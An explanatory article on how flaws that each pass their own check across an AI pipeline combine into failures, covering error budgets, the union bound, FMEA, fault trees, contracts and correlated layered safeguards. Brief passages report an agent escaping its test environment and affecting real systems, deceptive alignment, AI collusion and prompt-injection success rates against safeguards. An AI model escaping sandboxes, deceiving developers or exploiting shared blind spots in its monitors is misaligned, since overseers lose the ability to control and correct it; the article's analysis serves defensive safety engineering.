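# How individually acceptable flaws across an AI pipeline combine into unacceptable failures

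## What a compound failure is and how AI pipelines are checked

An AI pipeline is the sequence of stages that produces and runs an AI system, from data and training to evaluation and deployment. Teams place checks along the way, and a dataset, model or update moves to the next stage once it meets the pass mark. A compound failure is harm that occurs only when two or more flaws combine, each of which passed its own check. Reliability engineers, software testers and accident investigators see the same problem in other technologies, where a system can fail even though every part passed its checks.

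*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives the example of a technician who consults a maintenance assistant built on a language model. The assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and the technician follows it. The action is wrong, yet no component appears to have failed in isolation. Tests would typically score the retrieval step on whether the document matches the question and the model on whether its answer reflects the document, and both would pass here. Comparing dates would have prevented the error, but neither test includes that check.

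### The stages and their gates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages: data collection and curation, pre-training on very large datasets, post-training to refine the model, system integration, deployment, and monitoring with updates after release. System integration turns a model into a product. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The four-stage scheme includes integration and monitoring in deployment and treats evaluation as a separate stage.

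A gate is a check with a pass mark that a component or change must meet before it moves on. What it measures depends on the stage. For *It Comes in Notebooks*, Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe who had put machine learning models into working products. The practitioners' data gates check whether values fall in the expected range, whether all the expected features are present and how many entries are missing. One practitioner wrote tests that deliberately break the pipeline when data quality drops too low. Checks during training cover progress and cost, and one stops a run when the model's error has not fallen for three passes over the data. Before deployment, some practitioners run the model on samples that shift week by week, to imitate drift in real data. After release, they compare model variants on live users and set alerts, such as one for when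 the system automatically approves fewer claims than usual.

Applications built on language models have similar gates. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes one that requires at least 80% of test cases to be free of issues, at least 95% of safety tests to pass, and at least 80% of the cases that require retrieval to have explicit evidence. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the gates for ChatGPT updates at that time. The company ran evaluations on fixed datasets, had experts try out the model, applied safety tests that could block a launch, and then compared versions with a small number of users. It often tested many small training changes separately before combining them into one model, which it evaluated again.

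All of these marks leave room for flaws. A system that fails one safety test in twenty, for example, still clears the 95% mark. A flaw is a departure from the ideal in one stage, whether a bug, a bias, a gap or a deliberate trade-off. Teams have a reason to tolerate flaws. Pollanen (2026) explains in *The Price of Correlated Tests* that a release gate can fail by clearing a model that violates the requirement or by rejecting one that meets it. Requiring a pass on every test guards against bad releases, but it can also discard many good candidates.

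A passed check may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Xu (2026), in *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite*, examined 13 automatic checks on a deployed agent that builds interactive artifacts on request. Only two clearly separated builds that worked for users from builds that did not, and nine showed no detectable separation. The study covers one deployment over a short period, and its labels come partly from the system's own automated judge, but it is still a reason not to treat a long list of passed checks as a measure of safety.

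### Why teams set gates separately

The most obvious reason is the division of labour. Data engineers, model developers and operations staff use different tools and have different ideas of a good result, and coordinating takes time. One practitioner told Shome and colleagues about a team that, to save time, deliberately didn't tell operations about its development decisions. This allowed silent data errors, which caused no outright failure but degraded the model and affected business decisions. The practitioner estimated that a change to a database query could have caused damage "close to millions of euros". The team then added automatic alerts.

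Separate gates are also cheaper, because a data check can run before a team has paid for any training. One practitioner in the same study checks date ranges and features in advance for that reason. A test of the whole system must wait until every part exists, and it needs realistic inputs. Several practitioners used artificial data for early tests but acknowledged that it cannot reproduce the scale and distribution of production data.

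When outside suppliers provide part of a system, a team may be unable to inspect the other stages. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, the app's developer adapts it, and two unrelated hospitals provide the data for the adaptation. Outsourcing like this lowers costs and lets each organisation specialise, and the researchers regard it as a sign of a healthy industry. But a developer usually knows its direct suppliers and little about the suppliers behind them. If the adaptation data overlaps with the original model's training data, the adapted model may be overconfident on that material, and the developer would not know to look for it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar gap in knowledge. Developers know their models' failure modes but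 not how customers will use the models, customers may not know the failure modes, and no single actor has a complete picture.

### Component and system-level evaluation

Component evaluation means testing one stage, model or change on its own, with the rest held fixed or left out. System-level evaluation means testing the assembled system in the configuration and setting where people will use it. Published methods focus heavily on components. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of how well AI systems meet ethical principles from 257 academic articles. Of these, 57.3% assess the model, 42.6% its output, 25.4% how users interact with the output, and 16.2% the data or other inputs (some measures count more than once). Few cover interactions between parts of a system, which can cause harm even when each part works as intended. The review covers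 computing research up to 2023, so it does not show what companies test internally.

A system-level result also depends on the system tested. Pan and colleagues argue that reliability claims need measurements on the exact configuration in use. A team that changes a prompt, a tool or a workflow should retest the affected parts, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold.

### Four ways flaws combine

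In the simplest case, small losses accumulate. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports an experiment in which 19 language models edited documents over long simulated workflows in 52 professional fields. After 20 interactions, the frontier models of spring 2026 had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. The errors were sparse and severe, so a careful check of the right edit would have caught much of the damage. Spread evenly, the same loss would have been about 1.4% per interaction, which a reviewer looking at a single edit might well accept.

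An interaction is the difference between the joint effect of several flaws and the sum of their separate effects. It is worrying when the joint effect is larger. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a question-answering system that ran for eleven days before anyone noticed that its answer quality had fallen from 0.82 to 0.59 on a standard accuracy score. A rebuild of the search index had changed how the system compared texts, and 40% of the top results were now irrelevant. The language model wrote confident answers from whatever it received. Every health check passed because the checks measured things like each component's speed, error rate and uptime. The faulty index would probably have done much less harm if the model had declined to answer from irrelevant text, and the model's failure to decline does little harm when the index is good. OpenAI suspects that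 something similar happened with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, whose changes had each looked beneficial alone.

In a common-cause failure, one cause or shared assumption defeats several safeguards at once. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) includes a simulated agent with five steps: it identifies the entity a request concerns, fetches a profile, scores the risk, applies rules and formats the output. In one scenario, the first step has low confidence, but the four later steps build on its answer with a mean confidence of 0.875. Any one of those later steps would pass an accuracy check, but overall correctness, measured against the true answers, is only 0.41. Test suites have the same weakness. Pollanen notes that when one benchmark misses a flaw, similar ones tend to miss it too.

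Masking occurs when one flaw hides another from the test. Some of the checks that Xu studied load a finished build in a browser and probe it. If the testing software classes a build as unsafe to probe, it skips the probe and records the check as a pass, so a build that is broken badly enough passes every check that relies on the probe. Over four runs, the software skipped the probe on 144 of 895 broken builds and 1 of 972 acceptable ones. Under this rule, no check that needs a running build can detect more than about 84% of the broken ones. The four runs may include some of the same builds, but the share of broken builds skipped was close to 16% in each.

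### Measuring an interaction

Medical statisticians have a standard way to measure interactions. In a factorial trial, patients receive treatment A, treatment B, both or neither, and the researchers compare the four groups. The same comparison works for two flaws or two changes to an AI system. If R is the rate of harm, the interaction is

I = R(A and B) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither)

where R(A) is the rate with A alone and R(B) the rate with B alone. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give this formula for treatments with a yes-or-no outcome. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for risk factors under the name "interaction contrast", as in *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* (2024). It equals zero exactly when the two effects simply add. The last term is there because R(A) and R(B) both contain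 the background rate, so subtracting both takes it away once too often.

Two acceptable changes can produce an unacceptable system, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a team allows harm in at most 1% of uses. The rate is 0.2% with neither change, 0.4% with A alone and 0.5% with B alone, so each change passes. A adds 0.2 percentage points and B adds 0.3, so the additive prediction for both together is 0.7%, which also passes. But when the team runs both changes at once, the rate is 3%. The interaction is 3 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 2.3 percentage points, and a million uses would include 30,000 harmful ones instead of the predicted 7,000. More testing of A alone or B alone would not have revealed this, because R(A and B) has to be measured separately.

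The size of an interaction depends on the scale, meaning whether effects are assumed to add or multiply. In the example, A doubles the background rate and B multiplies it by 2.5, so if effects multiply, the two together should raise it fivefold to 1.0%, right at the limit. Walter and Belo point out that having no interaction on one scale implies having one on another. The additive scale is the natural choice for a limit on the absolute rate of harm because it counts the extra cases. A rate of 3% is far above either prediction, but for a system close to its limit, the choice of scale could affect whether the team expects it to pass.

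Interactions can also be negative. In another of Paul and Nandy's incidents, a scheduled job re-indexed a company's documents with a newer embedding model (software that turns text into numbers so that a computer can compare meanings). The component that encoded users' questions stayed on the old model, and for nine days the system gave answers based on irrelevant documents. Moving both components to the new model together would presumably have prevented the mismatch. Because either change alone does damage, a team that tested one change at a time would reject both halves of a sound upgrade.

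There are three main views on how to judge a whole pipeline from its parts. The first is that a team can set a limit on each component and accept the system if the limits add up to less than an overall ceiling. The second is that every safeguard will sometimes fail, so a team should stack independent safeguards that a flaw would have to get past one by one. The third is that much of the danger lies in how the parts affect one another, so the analysis should start with those interactions instead of the individual parts. The disagreement is over four questions: whether limits on the parts carry over to the whole, whether safeguards really fail independently, whether testing the assembled system is enough, and how many combinations a team needs to test.

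## The case for adding up limits on each component

No single team can fully understand a large system, so the simplest way to keep the whole system under control is to give each part a limit. Suppose a company will accept harm in at most 1% of uses and its pipeline has five stages. It can allow each stage to cause harm in 0.2% of uses, or it can allow a difficult stage 0.6% and the other four 0.1% each. Such a limit is called an error budget. Each team is responsible for a number it can measure, and if the system exceeds 1%, the company can look for the stage that exceeded its budget.

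Setting a limit for each component and adding up the limits seems to be the only practical way to manage a large system. Five components have 26 combinations of two or more, and twenty have over a million. A team that had to consider every combination could never say that its own part was good enough, because that judgment would change whenever another team changed something.

### Finding the failures to limit

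A budget has to cover a list of possible failures, and engineers have two standard ways to make that list. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upward from the components. In the procedure that NASA describes for software, analysts define the system and draw a diagram of its components and connections. For each component, they list the ways it could fail, such as a value out of range or a command that arrives out of order. They trace the effects of each failure on the component, its subsystem and the whole system, and rate the worst potential consequence. They also record how operators would detect the failure and what would compensate for it, propose design changes, and check what those changes would affect. The final document includes the problems that the team could not fix.

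Many industries also score each entry. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, apply the method to a machine learning pipeline with eleven steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback after deployment. For each failure, a team multiplies three ratings to get a risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

The detection rating is higher when a failure is harder to detect. Teams deal with the highest numbers first. One entry for the preprocessing step is that poor handling of missing values can bias the model, with a standard data-cleaning procedure as the control. Schmitt and colleagues, who work for the autonomous-vehicle company Torc and the testing firm TÜV Rheinland, left it to later work to demonstrate the method's benefits. A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (2026), reports on its use in practice.

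A risk priority number helps a team decide what to fix first, but it isn't a probability, and it describes one failure at a time. Suppose a team acts on any score above 100. It scores an outdated search index at 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 and a model that answers from irrelevant text at 4 × 5 × 4 = 80. The team acts on neither, and the table has no score for the two flaws together unless someone adds a line for it.

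Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI systems by sorting failures into four levels. The first covers technical components, such as a model that makes a wrong prediction. The second covers an agent's working loop, where each output looks plausible but the agent picks the wrong tool, relies on an old memory or does not stop when it should. The third covers conduct, such as unauthorised actions. The fourth covers networks of agents and their governance, where facts may be lost when one agent summarises for the next. An incident can involve all four levels. In some recent cybersecurity evaluations, an agent found a way out of its test environment, kept going, and affected real systems while oversight was weak.

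Their table lists 12 failure modes, with typical causes, warning signs and controls for each. For example, an agent's memory may keep outdated or planted information because nothing in it expires. One warning sign is that the agent repeats unsupported claims, and the controls include filtering what enters the memory and letting old entries decay. The list is wider than a conventional FMEA of a model would produce because it includes handoffs and human oversight. But the table has no rates or scores, so a team would still have to measure how often each failure occurs before setting a budget.

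Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. An analyst starts with an undesired event, such as the failure of a main engine, and reasons backward to its causes, as NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains. According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used the technique in 1962 to study the safety of the Minuteman missile's launch control system. After defining the system, the analyst places the undesired event at the top of the tree and connects it to its causes through logical gates, which are unrelated to the gates in a pipeline. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur.

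Lunt's *Fault Tree Analysis Presentation* gives the example of a fire protection system that fails to respond to a fire. This happens if the water system does not activate or the detection system misses the fire. The water system fails if the pump does not start or the nozzles are blocked. The detection system fails only if the heat detector and the smoke detector both fail. The tree therefore has three minimal cut sets, which *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* defines as the minimal combinations of component failures that cause the event at the top of the tree. They are the pump alone, the nozzles alone, and the two detectors together. Unlike the scores in an FMEA table, a fault tree can represent compound failures, provided the analyst thinks of them.

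### The union bound

Once a team has a list, it can limit the total with a result from probability theory called the union bound. For two failures A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

The subtraction is there because the first two terms count the cases where both occur twice. A probability cannot be negative, so leaving out that term can only make the total larger. For a third failure, treat "A or B" as a single event and repeat the step. For any number of failures,

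P(at least one failure) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ)

The bound holds even if the failures share a cause, trigger one another or never occur together, because its derivation doesn't require them to be independent. The best argument for error budgets is that a team can use one without knowing how its components' failures are related.

If each of five gates lets a harmful flaw through in at most 1% of releases, the chance that at least one gate does so in a given release is at most 5%. If each rate is exactly 1% and the gates err independently, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. If the gates always err on the same releases, it is 1%, and if no two ever err on the same release, it is 5%. Using the 5% bound instead of assuming independence therefore raises the estimate only slightly in this case.

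The bound also works for the fire protection system, but the limit for its two detectors depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose the pump fails to start 1% of the time, the nozzles are blocked 0.5% of the time, the heat detector fails 5% of the time, and the smoke detector fails 4% of the time. If the detectors fail independently, both fail 0.2% of the time, and the rates of the three cut sets add up to 1.7%. If they can fail for the same reason, the only safe limit on the pair is the smaller of their two rates, 4%, and the total rises to 5.5%. Counting on a backup to lower the failure rate therefore requires an assumption about dependence, which adding up alternative failures does not.

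Dividing a failure limit among components also increases the amount of testing needed. If a team tests randomly chosen cases and sees no failures, it needs about 300 cases to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 1,500 for a rate below 0.2%. Showing that a whole system is within a 1% limit therefore takes 300 full runs, while showing that each of its five stages is within 0.2% takes 7,500 component tests. After changing one stage, the team must repeat either the 300 full runs or that stage's 1,500 tests. Testing the component then saves money only if a full run costs more than five times as much as a component test, which may be the case when a full run involves a long task or a human reviewer. The union bound also applies to the confidence levels. Five statements that each have a 5% chance of error guarantee only 75% confidence that all are right, so guaranteeing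 95% confidence in all five would take even more tests.

### Long tasks

An agent may take hundreds of steps to complete a task, and small error rates then add up quickly. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the steps are independent and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.366

or about 37%. The chance falls to one half after 69 steps. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes will do better, because an error no longer has to ruin the task.

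Without independence, the union bound gives almost no information about this agent. A hundred failure rates of 1% add up to 100%, so the bound allows for failure every time. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, state the same result in terms of success. For m steps with success rates p₁ to pₘ,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

For 100 steps at 99%, the success rates sum to 99 and m − 1 is also 99, so the lower limit is zero. The upper limit is 99%. Both extremes are possible. If exactly one step fails on every task and the failures are spread evenly across the steps, every step has a 99% success rate and no task succeeds. If all the errors fall on the same 1% of tasks, the other 99% succeed. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that when failures tend to occur together, two steps in a row succeed more often than the product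 of their separate rates. For two components that back each other up, the same tendency makes a joint failure more likely than it would be if they failed independently.

Budgets are still useful for long tasks, but this makes them strict. To guarantee 95% success over 100 steps, a team has to hold each step to a failure rate of 0.05%. Assuming independence would relax that limit only to about 0.051%, so the strictness comes more from the number of steps than from the bound.

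### Differential privacy

Privacy researchers have made this approach work better than perhaps anyone else. An organisation that publishes statistics about a dataset, or trains a model on it, may reveal something about the people in it. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to the results. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in whether one person's record is present. A procedure M has ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

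P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. At ε = 0.5, the probability can change by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. An attacker who thought there was a 1% chance that someone was in the dataset could raise that estimate to at most 1.6% after seeing the result.

Under the basic composition theorem, each release can multiply the ratio of probabilities by at most e^ε, so across several releases the factors multiply and the epsilons add. Twenty releases that each look modest at ε = 0.5 have a total ε of 10. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the guarantee allows the attacker's estimate to rise from 1% to as much as 99.6%, though an actual attacker may learn much less.

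The organisation can prevent this with a privacy accountant, a program or procedure that keeps a running total and blocks any release that would push the total over a ceiling. With a ceiling of 3, it would allow the first six releases and block the seventh. The seventh release is no worse than the first, so a reviewer who looked at it alone would have no reason to reject it.

The advanced composition theorem can give a lower total in exchange for a small allowance δ, which is added to the right-hand side of the definition. For k releases that each satisfy ε-differential privacy, the total is

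ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

The first term grows with the square root of the number of releases, because leaks in opposite directions partly cancel. The theorem does not help in the example of twenty releases at 0.5. With δ at one in a million, the formula gives about 18.2, so the organisation should use the basic total of 10. For 1,000 releases at ε = 0.01, the basic total is also 10, but the formula gives about 1.8. The difference matters in model training, which can involve thousands of small noisy steps.

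Differential privacy composes this well because its definition includes the necessary conditions. The limit on each release holds whatever the attacker already knows and whatever else the organisation publishes, and all the limits refer to the same kind of harm. The accounting fails only for data that bypasses it, as when an engineer copies raw records into a log file. Many other properties lack this structure. For example, a system can fail a fairness standard that each of its parts meets.

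### Assume-guarantee contracts

Contracts extend the approach to components that depend on one another. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. An engineer can then check one component at a time, as long as each guarantee is strong enough to satisfy the next component's assumption. For the maintenance assistant that presented an outdated procedure as current, the model's contract could assume that every document is still in force. The retrieval component guaranteed only that documents matched the question, so comparing the two contracts would have exposed the gap before any technician used the system.

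Bhardwaj and colleagues list four conditions for connecting two agents in this way. The first agent's output must be of a type the second accepts. The first agent's guarantee, together with whatever the handoff preserves, must satisfy the second's assumptions. The first must not have permission to do anything the second's rules prohibit. And if the first agent recovers from an error, the resulting state must still satisfy the second's assumptions. This last condition is easy to overlook, because a component's tests may count a successful recovery as a pass without checking that state.

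For AI agents, a contract's guarantees can usually be only probabilistic. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes three layers of checks, illustrated with a care robot that visits residents and brings them water. The first layer checks the robot's plan against the user's request and the applicable policies before it acts. The second checks that the robot is certified to operate in its surroundings, and the third controls its movements. In the example, the layers meet their guarantees 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. These numbers and the other inputs to the estimates below are illustrative.

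| Method | Information needed | Chance that all three guarantees hold |
|---|---|---|
| Union bound | Each layer's own rate | At least 77.0% |
| Simple product | The same rates, assuming independence | 78.7% |
| Union bound with pairwise correction | Also how often each pair fails together | 83.0% |
| Inclusion–exclusion | Also how often all three fail together | 82.6% |
| Chain rule | Each layer's rate when the earlier layers have met their guarantees | 85.7% |

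The first figure is a sound minimum. The third is a maximum, not another minimum as Bensalem and colleagues present it, because it adds back every pairwise overlap and so overcounts the cases where all three layers fail. Their own inclusion–exclusion figure is lower. The last two methods are both exact and should agree, but their inputs conflict. The chain rule figures imply that the first two layers fail together 4.3% of the time, while the pairwise figures give 2%. A team using this method on a real system would need to estimate all the rates from the same set of runs.

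Bensalem and colleagues also warn that correlated failures can make the bounds misleading. If the rate at which each pair of layers fails together rises from 0.5% to 3%, the pairwise estimate improves from 78.5% to 86.0%, although no layer has become more reliable. The estimate improves because failures that coincide affect fewer runs in total when each layer's own failure rate stays the same. But more of the affected runs lose two or three protections at once, which the percentage doesn't show. This matters a great deal if one layer was supposed to catch another's mistakes.

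### What the view needs

A budget limits harm only if the list includes every relevant failure, each rate is accurate under the conditions the other components create, and harm arises only through the listed failures.

NASA's guide names incomplete lists as a weakness of software FMEA, and its sample ground rules show how a team can narrow the list before the analysis begins. One rule excludes failures caused by human error. Another treats the simultaneous failure of two components as not credible for critical hazards, the class below catastrophic. That can be reasonable for hardware that breaks rarely and independently, since two faults that each occur once in 10,000 hours will seldom coincide. But software doesn't wear out, and a flaw that has passed its gate may be present in every run. Two such flaws are always present together, and they need only the right input to cause harm.

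A component's measured error rate can also change with its surroundings. Pan and colleagues describe a simulator study of a self-driving car's perception system, in which researchers injected errors into the modules that detect objects and locate the car. A model that gave each module its own error rate, plus an extra rate triggered by errors in the other modules, fitted the results better than one that treated each module's errors as independent. Testing a module alone would measure only its own rate. Attackers can raise error rates even more. Bensalem and colleagues cite a finding that frontier language models ordinarily failed to recognise 12% of requests outside their permitted domain, but missed 71% when the requests were disguised. A budget based on the 12% rate would greatly underestimate failures under attack.

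Some budgets lack a usable rate. In Pan and colleagues' analysis of self-driving tests in California from 2017 to 2019, Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Zoox's rate per mile was about seven times as high. The counts alone would have ranked the companies in the wrong order. Other failures have no count at all. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) fills in an FMEA entry for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only appears to share its developers' goals. The entry rates the severity as catastrophic and the occurrence as "low but non-zero", which is a reason for concern but can't be added to numerical failure rates.

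Even a complete list with accurate rates leaves a gap if harm can occur when every component has worked as specified. The full inequality is

P(harm) ≤ P(F₁) + … + P(Fₙ) + P(harm and no listed failure)

and a component budget limits every term except the last. Imagine a hospital system with two components. One summarises a patient's record and, by design, lists the drugs taken in the past 30 days. The other checks a new prescription against that list. Each makes an error for 0.1% of patients, so among 10,000 patients, at most 20 are affected by an error in either component. But another 50 stopped taking a long-acting drug six weeks ago, still have it in their bodies, and now receive a prescription that reacts badly with it. The summary correctly omits the old drug, and the checker correctly finds no conflict on the list. The budget predicts harm to at most 0.2% of patients, and the actual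 figure is at least 0.5%.

Halving both error rates would not help any of those 50 patients. A contract might help if someone had written down the checker's assumption that the list includes every drug still active in the body, because a guarantee that covers only the past 30 days does not meet that assumption. But an engineer would have to recognise the assumption while both components were passing their tests. Hazard analysis based on control structure is one attempt to make finding such assumptions depend less on luck.

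## The case for stacking independent safeguards

In the hospital example, a pharmacist who asked every patient about drugs taken in the past year would sometimes hear about the long-acting drug and stop the new prescription. This could protect some of the 50 patients even if the pharmacist knew nothing about the software's 30-day limit. An error budget limits only the failures on its list, but a safeguard can also catch failures that nobody listed. Engineers call a series of such safeguards defence in depth, and they try to arrange them so that harm occurs only if they all fail together.

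### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of this approach comes from the psychologist James Reason, whose *Human error* (2000) compares each layer of defence to a slice of Swiss cheese. The layers include equipment such as alarms, people such as surgeons and control-room operators, and written procedures. Every slice has holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

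Reason gives two sources of holes. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually brief. At Chernobyl, for example, operators broke the plant's rules and switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and the people who write procedures, and those decisions need not have been mistakes. These conditions include understaffing, unreliable alarms and design faults, and they can lie dormant for years until an active failure and local circumstances turn them into an accident.

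A flaw that has passed its gate in an AI pipeline is usually a latent condition. An outdated document can sit in a search index for months before someone asks the question that retrieves it. Reason thinks latent conditions deserve the most attention because people can find and fix them before an accident, while the exact form of an active failure is hard to foresee.

Reason's Swiss cheese model became so popular that one safety expert recalled six speakers in a row showing diagrams of it at a conference. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* summarises it as holes that open and close at random and line up by chance. Chance alone would make accidents very rare in a system with many layers, but Reason's own examples of latent conditions include time pressure and fatigue, which can weaken several layers at once.

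### Defence in depth for AI

AI researchers borrowed the idea from older industries. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) observe that engineers tend to use layered defences where failures are very damaging, systems have many interacting parts, and nobody can predict everything that might go wrong. They argue for the same approach to advanced AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the Swiss cheese model to AI developers, with layers that include safety culture, information security, anomaly detection and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave).

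The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares stacking safeguards to infection control. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing are all imperfect, but together they can reduce infections substantially. They work in different ways, so a virus that gets past one may not get past another. But a person who distrusts health advice may skip all three.

*International AI Safety Report 2025*, a November update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), describes four layers of safeguards for AI. Developers train the model to avoid harmful behaviour, add filters when they build it into a product, and monitor its use after release. The fourth layer is society's ability to resist harm and recover from it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of a layered system that combines a safety-trained model with input and output filters and a content monitor.

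The weakness of individual safeguards is a good reason to combine them. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers given ten tries could still succeed about half the time using prompt injection, which relies on specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards. The figures come from AI developers and cover major models released up to July 2025. If the tries were independent, a success rate of only 7% per try would produce that result. A safeguard can therefore look strong in a single-attempt test and still give little protection against a persistent attacker.

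The 2026 edition defines defence in depth as several layers of independent safeguards. The US nuclear regulator's definition, which Ee and colleagues adapt, also requires independence. But installing several safeguards does not make them independent. The 2026 edition notes that layering mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks.

### What independence is worth

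Suppose an AI product has a model trained to refuse harmful requests, a filter on its outputs and a monitor that can stop a conversation. Each layer misses 10% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1%. Three mediocre safeguards would then work as well as one that catches 99.9% of harmful requests, which may be much harder to build. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, take the calculation further. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, independently, would all fail together only once in ten billion cases.

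The multiplication is valid only if the filter misses 10% of the requests that get past the model, and the monitor misses 10% of those that get past both. The actual miss rates may be higher, because a request that gets past the model could be unusually well disguised, and the same disguise could get it past the filter.

One event can also defeat several layers. Ee and colleagues describe an accident in January 1961, when a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of the bombs began its detonation process. It had four safety mechanisms, but the fall disengaged one and the breakup of the aircraft disabled two others. Only the fourth prevented a detonation. They use the accident to show the danger of relying on a few layers. The accident also shows why failure rates shouldn't be multiplied as if the layers were independent, since all three failures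 resulted from the same crash.

Reliability engineers often describe this dependence with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures caused by events that make its whole group fail at once. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is still the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. Typical values are 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher when components share a design, an environment or maintenance.

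The same idea can be applied to the AI product. With a beta factor of 10%, a tenth of each layer's misses have a common cause, so 1% of all harmful requests get past every layer. For the other 99%, the layers miss independently, at a rate of 9/99, or about 9.1%. The joint miss rate is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107

or about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the estimate that assumed independence. Out of a million harmful requests, about 10,700 would get through instead of 1,000.

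For n layers with the same miss rate q and beta factor β, the general formula is

P(all miss) = βq + (1 − βq)rⁿ, where r = (1 − β)q / (1 − βq)

Adding layers shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't change the first, so the joint miss rate can never fall below βq, which is 1% in the example. The table gives the joint miss rate when each layer misses 10% of cases.

| Layers | Independent | β = 1% | β = 10% | β = 30% |
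|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.08% | 1.82% | 3.51% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.07% | 3.04% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.10% | 1.00% | 3.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.10% | 1.00% | 3.00% |

At a beta factor of 10%, going from three layers to ten would reduce the joint rate only from 1.07% to 1.00%. Keeping three layers and halving the beta factor would reduce it to 0.59%. After the first few layers, a team gains more by removing common causes than by adding safeguards.

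Engineers often have to estimate the beta factor because joint failures are rare. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes a method for nuclear plants in which engineers grade a system in eight categories, convert the grades to numbers and divide the total by 51,000. The worst grades in all eight give a beta factor of 30%, and the best give 0.1%. These values are for industrial equipment, and AI safeguards may well fall outside the range, especially if a company builds its filter and its monitor from the same model.

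The beta factor is also a simplification, because a common cause may defeat two layers and leave a third intact. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares six models of shared failure that predict exactly the same rate of joint failure for any two components. In a system of 30 components with a beta factor of 50%, the average number that failed in the first failure event still ranged from about 2 to 15 across the models. A team that has tested its safeguards only two at a time therefore doesn't know how often all of them will fail together.

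### Choosing different weaknesses

Layered safeguards can do better than independence if their misses don't overlap. If three layers each miss a different 10% of harmful requests, no harmful request gets past all three. So the value of a new safeguard depends more on how many of the existing safeguards' misses it catches than on its overall miss rate.

Suppose a company has one filter that misses 10% of harmful requests and is choosing a second. Filter A misses only 5%, but the existing filter misses all of those requests too, so 5% still get through. Filter B misses 20%, but its misses are independent of the existing filter's, so only 2% get through. Filter B is the better choice, but a company that tested each filter separately would choose filter A.

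Dung and Mai apply this reasoning to alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems behave as people intend. They ask which of seven conditions could make each of seven techniques fail. The table gives their answers for five of the techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses ratings from an AI system. In weak-to-strong training, a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes the internal activity that corresponds to concepts such as honesty.

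| Condition | RLHF | RLAIF | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to bear the cost | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unclear | Safe |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Safe |
| Deceptive alignment emerges early | At risk | At risk | At risk | Safe | At risk |
| AI systems collude | Safe | At risk | At risk | At risk | Safe |
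| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | At risk | At risk | At risk | At risk | Safe |
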